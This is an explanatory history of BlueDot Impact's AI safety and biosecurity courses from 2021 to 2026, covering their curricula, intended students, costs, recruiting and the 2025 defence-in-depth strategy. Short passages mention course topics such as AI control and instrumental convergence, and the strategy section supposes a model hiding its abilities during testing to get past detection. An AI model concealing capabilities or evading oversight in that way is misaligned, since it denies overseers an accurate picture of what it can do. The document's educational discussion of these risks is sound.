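# BlueDot Impact and the AI Safety Fundamentals courses: how the strategy changed, 2021 to 2026

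## How did a Cambridge reading group become BlueDot Impact?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and on biosecurity. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. More than 10,000 people have since taken its courses, according to its *About us* page. Its headquarters are now in San Francisco. Its AI courses were first called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) and later AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF).

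People disagree about how much "AI safety" covers. The EA Forum's *AI safety* entry defines it as "the study of ways to reduce risks posed by artificial intelligence". (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.) *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a similarly broad reading, on which efforts against bias, misinformation and loss of privacy should be judged on their merits like any others. The Cambridge courses started with a narrower subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the chance that it ends in catastrophe. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The courses dealt mostly with AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A smaller part covered AI governance, meaning the laws, standards,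 company policies and treaties that shape how people build and use AI.

### A group that newcomers left

Jamie Bernardi, a physicist turned machine learning engineer, needed four years to reach the front of this field, by his own estimate in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine. In *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024), he recalled that beginners in 2020 were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, and to talk to researchers. But the posts were in no order, and beginners couldn't tell the important ones from the half-baked ones. Researchers spent hours repeating the basics in these conversations, which favoured people bold enough to ask experts naive questions.

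Bernardi was running a casual reading group in Cambridge on technical papers, and it had the same problem on a smaller scale. Newcomers turned up, could not follow and did not come back. The experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts, so they got little out of it either. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, of the local group Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge), discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. As Bernardi remembers it, the two planned only an onboarding course for the reading group.

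They tried it out from January to March 2021 with ten organisers of AI safety groups around the world, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. In late May they opened applications to anyone. Erwan expected about 50 applicants. Bernardi later put the number at 230, while Erwan's figures, from the same year, are 268 in one place and 258 in another. Each figure is around five times what Erwan had expected, though Erwan thought lockdowns might explain part of the demand.

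### What the students read and did

Ngo wanted the curriculum to give "a high-level understanding of the AI alignment problem" and of the main lines of research on it. The first half of the version Ngo published in October 2021 set out reasons to worry. Week one covered what AGI is and when it might arrive. Week two covered two ways training can go wrong. Designers may reward the wrong thing, because a complex goal is hard to write down as a reward (outer alignment), or the system may learn some other goal even though the reward was right (inner alignment). Students also read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources (instrumental convergence). Week three was about how a catastrophe might unfold.

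The second half covered proposed remedies. Some methods infer goals from human feedback or behaviour. Others break a hard task into parts that people can check, or set AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. Students also read about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The course ended with one week on governance.

Ngo had no time to write much of this material, so the course relied on existing readings, which seems to have helped it succeed. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to build an AI safety course and failed. Its organiser compared the two projects and concluded that the Cambridge team's use of existing readings explained more of the difference than money, seniority and time. Ngo's own explanation was that the team had started with a specific group of people who had a problem and made the smallest thing that would solve it.

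Choosing readings still meant favoring some views over others. One former student pointed out that the revised second week assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. The student had learned to question that assumption only through a reading that was no longer required. Ngo agreed and swapped in a paper by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that argues the point.

Students took the course in cohorts of about five, each with the same facilitator leading its discussion every week. Erwan ranked applicants by career stage and by their knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, then grouped people of similar rank. Each week, students read for about two hours and then joined a 90-minute video call. Facilitators had a guide with prompts for every session and could take an hour of training, which included role-playing an awkward discussion. After seven weeks, students could choose a project and spend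 about ten hours on it over four weeks.

The weekly call existed largely to get students to do the reading. Bernardi put the completion rate at 75 to 80 per cent, against about 20 per cent for large open online courses. When a reader asked, he explained that he meant attendance at all eight discussions and had quoted the figure from memory. The summer 2021 count is more reliable. About 120 of 168 students, or 71 per cent, came to at least three quarters of the sessions. That is high, but a course that selects its students from applicants has an advantage over one that anyone can join.

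### The organisers' verdict on 2021

Late that year Erwan published a long retrospective on the EA Forum. The summer round had 168 students and 28 facilitators, most of them outside Britain. The students who answered the closing survey had a median age of 24, and 82 per cent were men. Eleven of the facilitators were at the level of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a doctorate or professional standing in machine learning.

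On average, the students put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 68 per cent after the course, up from 57.5 per cent before it. They overwhelmingly rated the course two to ten times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. Some 42 per cent became more worried about AI, 5 per cent became less worried, and about half reported no change.

Students gave both career figures on the same form at the end of the course. Erwan reasonably asked for them together because applicants have a motive to overstate their commitment when they apply, but people who have just spent two months on a course may also misremember their earlier plans. Only 83 of the 168 replied, and they were probably the keener ones. The starting figure is perhaps more informative than the rise, because these students already thought they were more likely than not to have a career in AI safety.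 The course was mostly speeding up people who were already heading into the field.

Erwan's own account of the benefits fits that reading. Erwan listed accountability first, meaning that the course got people who already cared about AI safety to work through a good curriculum. The other benefits were the contacts participants made, faster career progress, a better understanding of AI risk among effective altruists generally, and what the organisers had learned about running such a programme. The list of mistakes was longer. Erwan had run the programme without a proper team. The application form's questions were vague, so the programme had probably missed some good applicants who gave terse answers. A few cohorts lost all their participants, and the scheduling tool let people in India mark only one hour a day as available.

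For January to March 2022, Erwan planned separate tracks for alignment and governance, an £800 stipend for facilitators, in-person groups where enough students lived close together, a careers fair and some mentoring for projects. Erwan left open whether the course should "go big", perhaps to more than a thousand people a year, or concentrate on the applicants most likely to contribute to research, and was unsure that anyone could identify those applicants accurately.

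Sources number these rounds differently. The January 2022 round was the third, counting the ten-person pilot, but some accounts leave out the pilot and call it the second. BlueDot Impact now lists a 2022 course for 400 people as its "first", although the same team had already run two rounds in 2021.

### Two early objections

Some people already in the field thought the course unnecessary. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and expected anyone serious to do the same. Bernardi conceded that a person willing to work through the sources alone was plausibly the sort who would make a successful researcher, and that in the early days graduates of the course had little to go on to. But he argued that self-teaching wastes the time of people who have other good uses for it, and that even a determined self-starter may never find the most important ideas. He added that the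 field would eventually need more people, and that outsiders can criticise it or spot its gaps only once somebody has laid it out.

A commenter then pointed out that two research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had public reading guides by 2017, as did the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The commenter had found one of these guides very useful. Bernardi therefore exaggerated in describing a field with nothing but blog posts and busy experts. The guides' existence does less to weaken the case for the course, because a guide that few beginners know about helps few of them, and it gives them nobody to read with. The same commenter thought the course was a real improvement, and had noticed that most people who came for career advice did not know they could read its curriculum for free on their own.

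The other objection was that a course on AGI would spread the idea that AGI was within reach, and that some people who heard it might build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this a reasonable worry before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He answered that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in safety, and that after ChatGPT the whole world was discussing AGI anyway, so the course could add little. Neither answer settles the matter. Applicants to a safety course will naturally profess an interest in safety, which does not show what they went on to do. The ChatGPT argument applies only to the later rounds, so it could not have justified starting in 2021. Bernardi admitted that his answers did not satisfy everyone. The team went ahead because it judged wider access to the field worth the risk.

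### Leaving EA Cambridge

Bernardi had meant to run the courses alongside his own research on safer learning algorithms, but demand grew so quickly that the courses became his main work. By his account, he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. It spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism because, its founders said, they wanted to work only on the courses.

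The founders' announcement in late 2022 described a broader purpose than BlueDot Impact's later reputation would suggest. The organisation existed to increase the number of people working "in an informed way" on some of the world's most pressing problems, and the statement of purpose did not mention AI. The founders believed that many capable people wanted to do such work but held back from changing careers, and that studying with others for several weeks and seeing what jobs were available might persuade them to switch.

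This helps to explain why the same team also taught a course on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for conventional animal products. The founders had already been running the course, and they thought the seminar format could serve many causes; in 2021 Erwan had listed climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security as further candidates. The announcement made no special argument for alternative proteins. Saunter had written the original protein curriculum, according to *Welcome to the Fundamentals Program*, the EIT Food Alt Protein Project's later adaptation of it. Protein Production Technology's *Alternative Protein Fundamentals Programme* describes almost the same format as the AI course: eight weeks, two to three hours of reading a week, and a 90-minute discussion with a facilitator. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, helped develop the protein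 course.

By 30 November 2022, when Hear This Idea released *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations*, BlueDot was also preparing a course on catastrophic biological risks. It later dropped its alternative proteins course. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, written after the move to London in 2023, lists only two course brands, AI Safety Fundamentals and Biosecurity Fundamentals, and gives a narrower aim focused on powerful new technologies.

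### The changes of name

The name BlueDot Impact won easily in a survey the founders ran, but it annoyed some people in biosecurity because BlueDot, a Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases, was already active in the field. The founders talked to that company, kept the name, and promised always to include "Impact". They also pointed out that the public would mostly see the names of individual courses, "though this might change with time".

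BlueDot still called its AI course AGI Safety Fundamentals when it advertised the February 2023 round. In June 2023, in a call for applications to its governance course, it announced that it had renamed the website AI Safety Fundamentals and said it would post an explanation within a week. No such post has been found, so BlueDot's reason for dropping "AGI" is unknown. The change may have been meant to suit its audience, since BlueDot was teaching British policymakers by that autumn, but this is a guess. When the entrepreneur Soroush Pour interviewed Bernardi in September for *Getting started in AI safety & alignment* (2023), the courses and the organisation had separate websites.

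BlueDot later combined the course sites into a single site under its own name. The notice announcing this is undated, but it says 3,500 people had been trained, the figure BlueDot's history gives for 2024, so it was probably written in late 2024 or early 2025. BlueDot did explain this move. Its staff were copying every technical change across several websites, more students were taking both AI and biosecurity courses, and a common name would make it clear that one organisation ran them all.

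The name AI Safety Fundamentals remained in use after the old site closed. BlueDot Impact kept calling its alumni network the AI Safety Fundamentals Community, and a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still runs an eight-week introductory reading group called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

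## How did the courses and their intended students change from 2022 to 2024?

### The governance course

AI governance had its own course by early 2022, although BlueDot dates its expansion into the subject to 2023. In summer 2021 the Cambridge organisers wrote a short governance curriculum that replaced the last three weeks of readings for some cohorts. They then worked with governance researchers and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, on a full course to start in January 2022. In the launch post, *AI Governance Course* (late 2021), the organisers explained that no single introduction to the field covered it in breadth and depth, kept newcomers reading, told them about jobs and could take large numbers of people. The new course had eight weeks of readings and discussions and a four-week project, and took two to four hours a week.

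BlueDot Impact opened its first governance course in July 2023, with a redesigned curriculum. It had promised the course for early that year when it advertised the February 2023 alignment round. The founders' old team had already run a governance course, but BlueDot did not exist until August 2022, which is probably why its history gives the date as 2023.

BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* lists the students' readings, which began with machine learning, the catastrophes that AI might cause, and why safety is hard to achieve. The catastrophes included powerful systems acting against human interests, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and AI making wars worse. The fourth unit covered standards and regulations, such as security requirements and tests for dangerous abilities, for the most advanced models.

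The next two units dealt with countries that do not regulate AI. One approach is for a group of cautious countries to stay ahead in AI through export controls on chips, better information security and immigration policy, and to use that lead to reduce the risks. Another is to bring more countries into the group by treaty, with ways to check compliance that do not expose private information. The seventh unit surveyed other ideas, including slowing AI down now and a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a reading list by Reynolds, a student, includes an essay by Katja Grace on slowing down and Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the field under this unit. The course ended with careers and projects.

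The advisers included Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge and the legal scholar Claire Boine. The advisers gave the course a definite point of view. A plan for cautious countries to keep a lead depends on deciding which countries are cautious, and students from other countries may disagree. Some participants and a facilitator raised a similar objection to the governance session of BlueDot's alignment course, according to Adam Jones's (2024) *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. They found that the discussions centred too much on the United States or treated Russia too readily as a bad actor.

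The governance course's intended students changed within a year. In June 2023 BlueDot Impact said the course would suit people with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds, and students or others early in their careers. The 2024 course page, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, listed policymakers first, then policy researchers at institutes and universities, then technical people, and no longer mentioned students. It also discouraged anyone who wanted to learn how to deploy AI safely in a business from taking the course. Both versions said that at least a quarter of participants would fit none of the descriptions, so a promising student could still get in.

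In October 2023 BlueDot started a pilot biosecurity course in the same format for 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology. They studied the history of pandemics and then technical and policy proposals for preventing, detecting and responding to catastrophic ones. Discussing how pandemics might start can give someone ideas for causing one, and BlueDot said it was working with people in biosecurity to limit that risk through the choice of readings, the training of facilitators and other safeguards.

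### From career changers to "decision-makers"

When BlueDot Impact launched in 2022, it wanted to help people make "the career-switching leap". The February 2023 alignment round still had that purpose and was mainly for software engineers and students of technical subjects who could go on to alignment research. BlueDot also welcomed organisers of local groups.

By March 2024, BlueDot Impact was describing its goal differently. In a summary of its 2023 impact report, it said it wanted "a world where decision-makers are equipped" to make powerful technologies benefit everyone. Its theory of change, or account of how the courses were meant to lead to that result, had three parts. BlueDot would find motivated and thoughtful people who might have a large effect. It would motivate and equip them by having them weigh the arguments for worrying about a risk and giving them ways to assess possible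 remedies. Finally, it would connect them to opportunities, partly by working with recruiters at other organisations.

BlueDot Impact made its fullest argument for the new audience in the Case for Support, a fundraising document from June 2024. It argued that nobody has both the ability and the incentive to steer technologies such as AI. Governments, it said, pay badly, struggle to hire talented people and train their staff poorly or not at all. Technology companies hire the most capable people, but they are racing each other and have reasons to cut corners. BlueDot proposed to train influential people in both governments and companies. It said its former students included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, government policymakers, startup chief executives and journalists.

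Training can plausibly help an official who does not understand AI, but it does much less to change the incentives BlueDot described, because an engineer who finishes the course goes back to a company that is still racing its competitors. BlueDot's answer seems to be that motivated people inside a company can change what it does. Its best example was the former students who had worked on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies, which set out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable.

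The new description also didn't fit many of the students. In mid-2024 BlueDot Impact described the typical participant in its alignment course as a working professional in a rich English-speaking country, usually with several years' experience and a background in software or machine learning. Few such people decide what a government or an AI company does. The course was still meant to move them into technical safety research. When a few students complained that the last sessions focused too much on careers, Jones (2024) replied in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the application pages had made this purpose clear. Even in the Case for Support, the main evidence was the number of former students working in AI safety. It gave no count of officials or executives who had acted differently because of a course.

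On the alignment side, BlueDot did change its view of undergraduates. In summer 2021, the median age of students who answered the closing survey was 24. By June 2024, BlueDot had stopped aiming advertisements at university students, who were cheap to reach but, it said, made much weaker participants and could often study the same subjects through a university group. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that undergraduates attended 5.9 sessions on average and professionals 7.6. Jones decided to keep favouring professionals and to start favouring PhD students too.

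Picking out the best individuals was harder. Erwan had doubted in 2021 that anyone could do it accurately, and the results of the March 2024 round supported this view. Facilitators did single out 11 per cent of the applicants whom staff had rated "strong yes", compared with 5 per cent of the others, but the "strong yes" group was hardly more likely to submit a high-quality project and no more likely to attend regularly. Jones suspected that these people were keener but also busier. Some held senior posts and saw no need for a project because their jobs already involved similar work. If Jones was right, BlueDot's usual measures of a good student would undervalue the influential people it now wanted most.

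### Larger courses with the same staff

BlueDot kept its courses part-time because it expected the most skilled and ambitious people to have demanding jobs already. The courses took about five hours a week over two to three months, so students could take them without resigning or taking leave. The part-time format also meant that each student needed a weekly meeting at a workable hour, with the same small group and a competent facilitator, throughout the course.

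The team could barely manage the alignment course that began in January 2022. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for it and made 342 offers. Two people spent two weeks judging the applications, and one person then spent three months full-time on logistics. Facilitators were so scarce that the organisers sent last-minute messages to everyone they knew. Nobody could reliably tell who had done the reading or come to a session.

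Over the next two years BlueDot automated most of this work. Its software sorted applications against set criteria, recorded when people were free, formed the cohorts and tracked attendance. Students could now move themselves to another cohort, which had previously taken a member of staff five to ten minutes per student. By 2024 the logistics of a course took about a fifth of one person's time. BlueDot could start a new course every month instead of needing four or five months between courses, and it said the team was no bigger.

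BlueDot also began to pay Teaching Fellows, facilitators on short-term contracts who each led five to ten cohorts. Candidates had to lead a mock discussion. Volunteers' spare time no longer limited the number of students, and each fellow got far more practice than someone who led one group a year. The change also gave a few people more influence over what students took from the readings.

BlueDot intended these changes to make the courses cheaper, but its cost figures are hard to compare. It put the cost per student at roughly £440 for the 2022 alignment course and £1,200 for 2023, and expected £550 for 2024, but did not say what the figures include. The £440 figure is for a single course, while in 2023 BlueDot built its software, redesigned the alignment course and created two others, so some of the rise was probably investment.

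The expected fall in cost per student depended on growth. BlueDot trained 800 people in 2023 and planned to train about 3,000 in 2024. At the costs it gave, its spending would rise from £960,000 to about £1.65 million, for nearly four times as many students. It seems to have trained far fewer. In March 2024 BlueDot said its AI courses had just over 2,000 graduates in total. In the notice about merging its websites, written around the end of the year, it said it had trained 3,500 people. The counts are rough (the number of countries its students came from fell from 120 to 110 between the June document and the notice), but they suggest roughly 1,500 new students. If BlueDot spent what it had planned, each of them cost about twice the expected £550.

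### Recruiting strangers

Until 2023 BlueDot did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. In the alignment round of March 2024, 60 per cent of the people it accepted had still come on someone's recommendation. A fifth of those accepted had heard of the course through the effective altruism community, and another 15 per cent through 80,000 Hours, which has roots in the same movement. BlueDot also paid for advertisements on LinkedIn, but accepted only 14 per cent of the applicants who came through them. A third of those accepted dropped out, and Jones counted none of them as strong participants.

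For the June 2024 round, BlueDot tried new advertisement designs on five platforms. Each accepted applicant cost £227.59 on LinkedIn and £345.30 on Twitter. Applications cost about £1,575 each on Reddit and £805 each on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology workers, and BlueDot accepted none of them. DEV, a site for programmers, brought no applications. Staff estimated how much credit the advertisements deserved for each applicant, so someone who clicked one after hearing about the course from a friend might count as 0.7 of a person.

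BlueDot judged the LinkedIn applicants slightly better than the rest and said it had accepted a larger share of them. Based on its own prices, though, it accepted about a third of the applicants from LinkedIn and two fifths of those from Twitter. The numbers were probably small enough that either result could be due to chance.

The tests showed that advertising could bring in acceptable applicants BlueDot would not otherwise have reached. Each LinkedIn recruit cost the equivalent of two fifths of BlueDot's expected total spending per student that year. BlueDot roughly estimated that biosecurity applicants cost at most half as much, and it suspected that other advertisers were bidding up the price of reaching programmers. The course was still running when BlueDot published the analysis, so nobody knew whether these recruits would finish it. Some of the people who saw the advertisements on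 Twitter and Reddit already worked in AI safety, and BlueDot acknowledged that they might be the wrong audience.

The difficulty lay in selection as well as advertising. In March BlueDot had accepted 58 per cent of applicants who came through 80,000 Hours and 63 per cent of those from LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Jones thought that these applicants were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of the problem and to have worked out how they would contribute. Those are sensible things to look for in someone about to change careers, but they put capable newcomers at a disadvantage, so BlueDot rewrote its application form and published advice on how to answer it.

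### What changed in the alignment course

Ngo's original course had relied on existing readings, but by 2024 BlueDot had found that these were not enough. It argued that academics get little reward for explaining ideas clearly and that nobody had explained many of the arguments accessibly, so staff began to write their own introductions. Students particularly liked one on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly.

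BlueDot also removed the introductory week on machine learning. This "week 0" had readings and exercises but no discussion of its own. Students had to finish it in the same week as an icebreaker meeting, and many confused the two. For the June 2024 round, BlueDot moved the essential material into week one and made some of the other readings optional.

The same round gained a session on technical work to make models withstand inputs designed to cause bad behaviour (adversarial robustness), remove dangerous knowledge from trained models (machine unlearning), and prevent harm even from a system that is trying to get round its safeguards (AI control). Control had previously been in the governance week, where it didn't fit, and the course hadn't covered the other two. Another reason for the addition was that most BlueDot courses had eight sessions and this one had seven. Students rated the new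 readings well but thought control was the least relevant of the three topics, and by October Jones was considering dropping it.

The early curriculum included agent foundations, which is theoretical work on what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. In early 2023, according to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, governance was the default topic for the seventh week and agent foundations was an alternative. By October 2024, agent foundations was no longer in the curriculum. BlueDot did not discuss the cut in its published notes on that year's changes.

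A commenter on the EA Forum, who was tempted to design a course on conceptual alignment, called the decision "quite reasonable". If advanced AI may arrive soon, slow theoretical work has less time to produce results. Most beginners would also get little from one week of it, and many would wonder why they were studying it. But the commenter thought the cut left a gap for people who already knew the basics and wanted to go deeper into theory. The commenter's course would be less introductory than the nearest existing one and intended for more technical students, with backgrounds in subjects such as mathematics, physics or computer science.

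The gap matters more if the methods that stayed in the course are not enough. One facilitator in the June round suggested that these methods did not help students see how anyone might solve the fundamental problems of alignment. A short course for engineers who want jobs could reasonably leave those problems out, since far more of the available jobs involve testing and improving current models than solving them.

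By the autumn the staff were also questioning the format. Anyone who missed a round had to wait about four months for the next, and in September 2024 BlueDot Impact proposed splitting the two AI courses into modules. In December it began offering a five-day version of the alignment course. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* listed students considering a technical safety career among the people it would suit, so BlueDot had not entirely stopped catering to them.

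### The plans for 2025

In its Case for Support, BlueDot asked donors for $5 million to cover 2024 to 2026. Open Philanthropy, its main known funder, recommended about half that amount in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024). BlueDot expected to train about 5,000 people in 2025 and wanted to design five to ten new courses that year, with influential organisations helping to choose the topics and find the students. Its tentative list included cybersecurity for AI companies and pandemic policy. BlueDot also planned to open its software to the roughly 100 student groups that ran their own versions of its courses, often with old curricula and hundreds of hours of avoidable administration. Sharing the software would give BlueDot data on promising students, which it could pass to organisations that were hiring.

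BlueDot launched new courses, starting with Future of AI, but shelved the platform because almost every group wanted its own readings, facilitators or format, and a small team could not support them all. It also appears to have missed its student target by about half. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance* page gave a total of just over 6,000 alumni in December 2025, up from 3,500 around the start of the year.

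## Why did BlueDot rebuild its programme in 2025 and 2026?

BlueDot replaced the growth plan in its Case for Support within about a year. In 2025 it announced a new set of courses, based on a strategy for protecting society from dangerous AI. Before finishing them, it also began paying people to enter the field and looking for founders for new organisations.

BlueDot Impact traced the new courses to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even specialists. BlueDot's staff concluded that progress was not going to slow down. They reviewed their existing courses and decided that they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

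Faster AI progress may not be a reason to broaden the courses, because if dangerous AI is close, a small field might do better to concentrate on the work that will help soonest. BlueDot Impact had also proposed a wider range of courses to donors six months before OpenAI announced o3, so the model probably added urgency to something BlueDot already wanted to do. In 2025, it tried for the first time to derive its courses from a strategy for the whole field.

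### Five layers of protection

The staff found such a strategy hard to write. BlueDot Impact's *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, a set of working notes, records that they had read other people's plans and still did not know where to begin. One idea was to take the most pressing risks from an MIT database and imagine how each might unfold under different assumptions, such as how soon powerful AI arrives, who builds it and how difficult alignment is. They would then write out every step leading to disaster. For bioterrorism, the steps began with a radicalised person and an AI system able and willing to help.

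They also interviewed more than 50 people working on AI safety. They asked how soon AI would pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep under control, how fast its most advanced abilities would spread to bad actors, whether it would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. People who worried most about bad actors leaned towards central government control over who trains and uses AI, while those who worried most about concentrated power leaned towards letting many groups train it and making society more resilient to the results. Both fears were among the main threats that BlueDot staff member Li-Lian Ang discussed in the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025).

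BlueDot responded with defence in depth, an idea it took from nuclear power and aviation. A reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safe control rods, so that no single failure causes a disaster. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI:

- Prevent: stop rogue, hostile or unsafe groups from building unacceptably dangerous systems, through regulation, treaties and control over computing power.
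- Detect: find out what a system can do before it causes harm, through tests, audits and interpretability research.
- Constrain: keep a system under control even if it has dangerous abilities. Most of the alignment course belonged here.
- Withstand: prepare society for attacks that get through, with better biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response.
- Adapt: manage the wider changes that AGI would bring, including economic reform and, in BlueDot's words, "redefining human purpose (no biggie)".

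Each layer needs different specialists, such as treaty negotiators and chip security experts for prevention, or economists and philosophers for adaptation. BlueDot argued that some safeguards are bound to fail and nobody knows which, so the field needs people working on all of them. It wanted "an entire defensive workforce", whereas the older courses had mostly aimed to produce AI safety researchers and policy specialists.

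This reasoning protects BlueDot from relying entirely on one strategy that turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement. BlueDot conceded that people would disagree fiercely about what counts as "dangerous", and said the real debate was over "how thick" each layer should be. Someone who wants AI development spread widely would make the first layer very thin. Someone afraid of terrorists would make it thick, which might make the first person more afraid, because a government that can stop everyone else from training AI holds a great deal of power.

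The comparison with a reactor also depends on the layers failing independently. In a reactor, backup cooling can still work when a control rod sticks. In AI, a model that hides its abilities during testing gets past the detection layer, and its developers may then see no reason to constrain it. Several layers are still better than a single safeguard, though probably by less than in a reactor.

### The courses that followed

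BlueDot planned a short introduction, four foundational courses and a set of advanced ones. It meant to start with the foundational courses in late 2025 and add the rest over the next year. Readers can compare this plan with the list of courses BlueDot later published and with its November 2026 home page.

| Planned in 2025 | Meant for | On offer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI | Anyone | A free introduction of up to two hours |
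| AGI Strategy | Leaders and entrepreneurs | 25 hours; the usual first course for everyone |
| AI Governance | Policymakers | 25 hours, as Frontier AI Governance |
| Technical AI Safety | Machine learning engineers | 30 hours |
| Defensive Engineering | People building protective infrastructure and response systems | No course of this name |
| Advanced courses | People tackling specific problems in each subject | A 30-hour project course in technical safety |

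BlueDot also ran a 30-hour biosecurity course in 2026, which the plan had not listed separately. It covers pandemics and AI-assisted biological attacks, and students need no background in biology. In practice it seems to have replaced Defensive Engineering, though BlueDot has not explained the difference. The other parts of that subject, such as crisis response, have no online course, and neither does the "adapt" layer.

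Apart from AGI Strategy, BlueDot's main courses in 2026 covered the same subjects as in 2024: technical safety, governance and biosecurity. This may be because BlueDot had too few staff. Its plan depended on hiring a specialist for each subject to identify what was holding up progress, recruit able people, train them and place them in jobs, but in late 2025 it still had only five staff. BlueDot gave Adam Jones, who worked on the alignment course before moving to Anthropic, as an example of where a specialist post could lead.

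BlueDot changed the intended audience for its AGI Strategy course within a year. The plan had described it as a course for leaders and entrepreneurs. The 2026 course page, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, lists experts in fields such as policy, security and engineering who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance jobs who want the wider picture first, and newcomers who are serious about "making big moves". Teachers, lawyers and community organisers have taken the course. BlueDot now tells applicants that it does not care about their CVs, whereas in 2021 Erwan ranked applicants by career stage and knowledge.

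Students examine how quickly AGI might arrive, the good and bad outcomes that could follow, the incentives of companies and governments, and the strategies people have proposed. The first unit covers the race between companies to build AGI, according to AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, a local version of the curriculum. By the end, students should have a view on which threats matter most and know what they will do next. BlueDot aims the course at people who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan. That is a sensible way to find people who will act, but it may put off those who would dispute the premise.

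AGI Strategy takes five days or five weeks, with the same content. For every unit, students spend three hours reading and writing and two hours in a video discussion with about eight people. The course takes roughly half as many hours as the older ones did, in large part because it has no project phase. Students who want to do a project can take the separate project course, which requires coding experience and includes weekly mentoring.

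BlueDot no longer lists its five-day fast-track courses and does not seem to have published a reason for ending them, but most of its courses now have a five-day version. In 2025 it also began running courses monthly, so people who missed a round no longer had to wait months for the next.

People BlueDot does not admit can study elsewhere. Landes (2026) explained in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that any group may use the curricula without permission if it credits BlueDot and gives its version a distinct name. BlueDot publishes most of its software but does not host it for others, having shelved the platform it planned for student groups. It asks groups that run the courses to tell it about outstanding participants. The Montréal group planned to teach 10 to 12 people over five Monday evenings from late November 2026.

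### From training people to finding them work

BlueDot changed how it described its purpose as its courses changed. In 2024 it wanted to equip decision-makers. Later it aimed to build the workforce needed to "safely navigate the transition to advanced AI", and by late 2025 it was using the broader phrase it still uses, "the workforce that protects humanity". In *BlueDot Impact*, a profile on the jobs site Impactpool, BlueDot said it went beyond courses because "training alone isn't enough". Its goal was to get people working on the most important problems.

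Employers seem to have told BlueDot much the same. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) includes an article on the hiring needs of more than ten AI safety organisations. They most wanted people who could "hit the ground running", and a 25-hour introduction cannot prepare most beginners to do that. BlueDot has not said that this finding led it to offer grants and full-time programmes, but they are an obvious response.

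BlueDot Impact's target for the size of the field also made courses look insufficient. In late 2025, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios", but gave no calculation for the target. The field would have to more than double every year for five years. Even if all of BlueDot's 6,000 or so alumni at the time had gone to work in it, the total would still have been under a tenth of the target. Existing organisations also have nowhere near enough vacancies for 100,000 workers, so people would have to start new ones. Even at $100,000 each, the workers would cost $10 billion a year.

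BlueDot therefore launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund for new projects. Within two months, the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for their companies, about $50 million in total. BlueDot invited a handful to "incubator weeks", where they worked on their ideas in person. By then it had granted $130,000 for a tool to assess risk for AI insurance and for work on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

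This approach suited founders who arrived with an idea. To get founders working on problems it had chosen, BlueDot tried a "startup studio". Its staff would study a problem in depth before recruiting anyone, then approach people who had already built companies. They reasoned that past success is the best predictor of success in a new company. The older courses, by contrast, had mostly taken people early in a career change.

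The studio's first project was protective equipment for pandemics. BlueDot considered biological weapons one of the earliest ways AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. It spent three weeks researching them and interviewed more than 50 experts. It imagined an attacker releasing ten pathogens, each about as contagious as COVID-19, that would each kill a fifth of the people they infected. Governments would order lockdowns, which last only while people at home have food, water and power. The workers who supply these would stay away if they expected to catch the disease and kill their families. BlueDot said the United States had enough N95 masks to protect health workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for other essential workers. It guessed that 30 per cent or more of the population might die.

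BlueDot proposed stockpiling reusable rubber respirators, which protect better than N95s and cost less over several months of use because each filter lasts six to twelve months. BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time. The death toll is a guess about an extreme scenario, but the case for respirators does not depend on it, since a milder pandemic could also keep essential workers at home.

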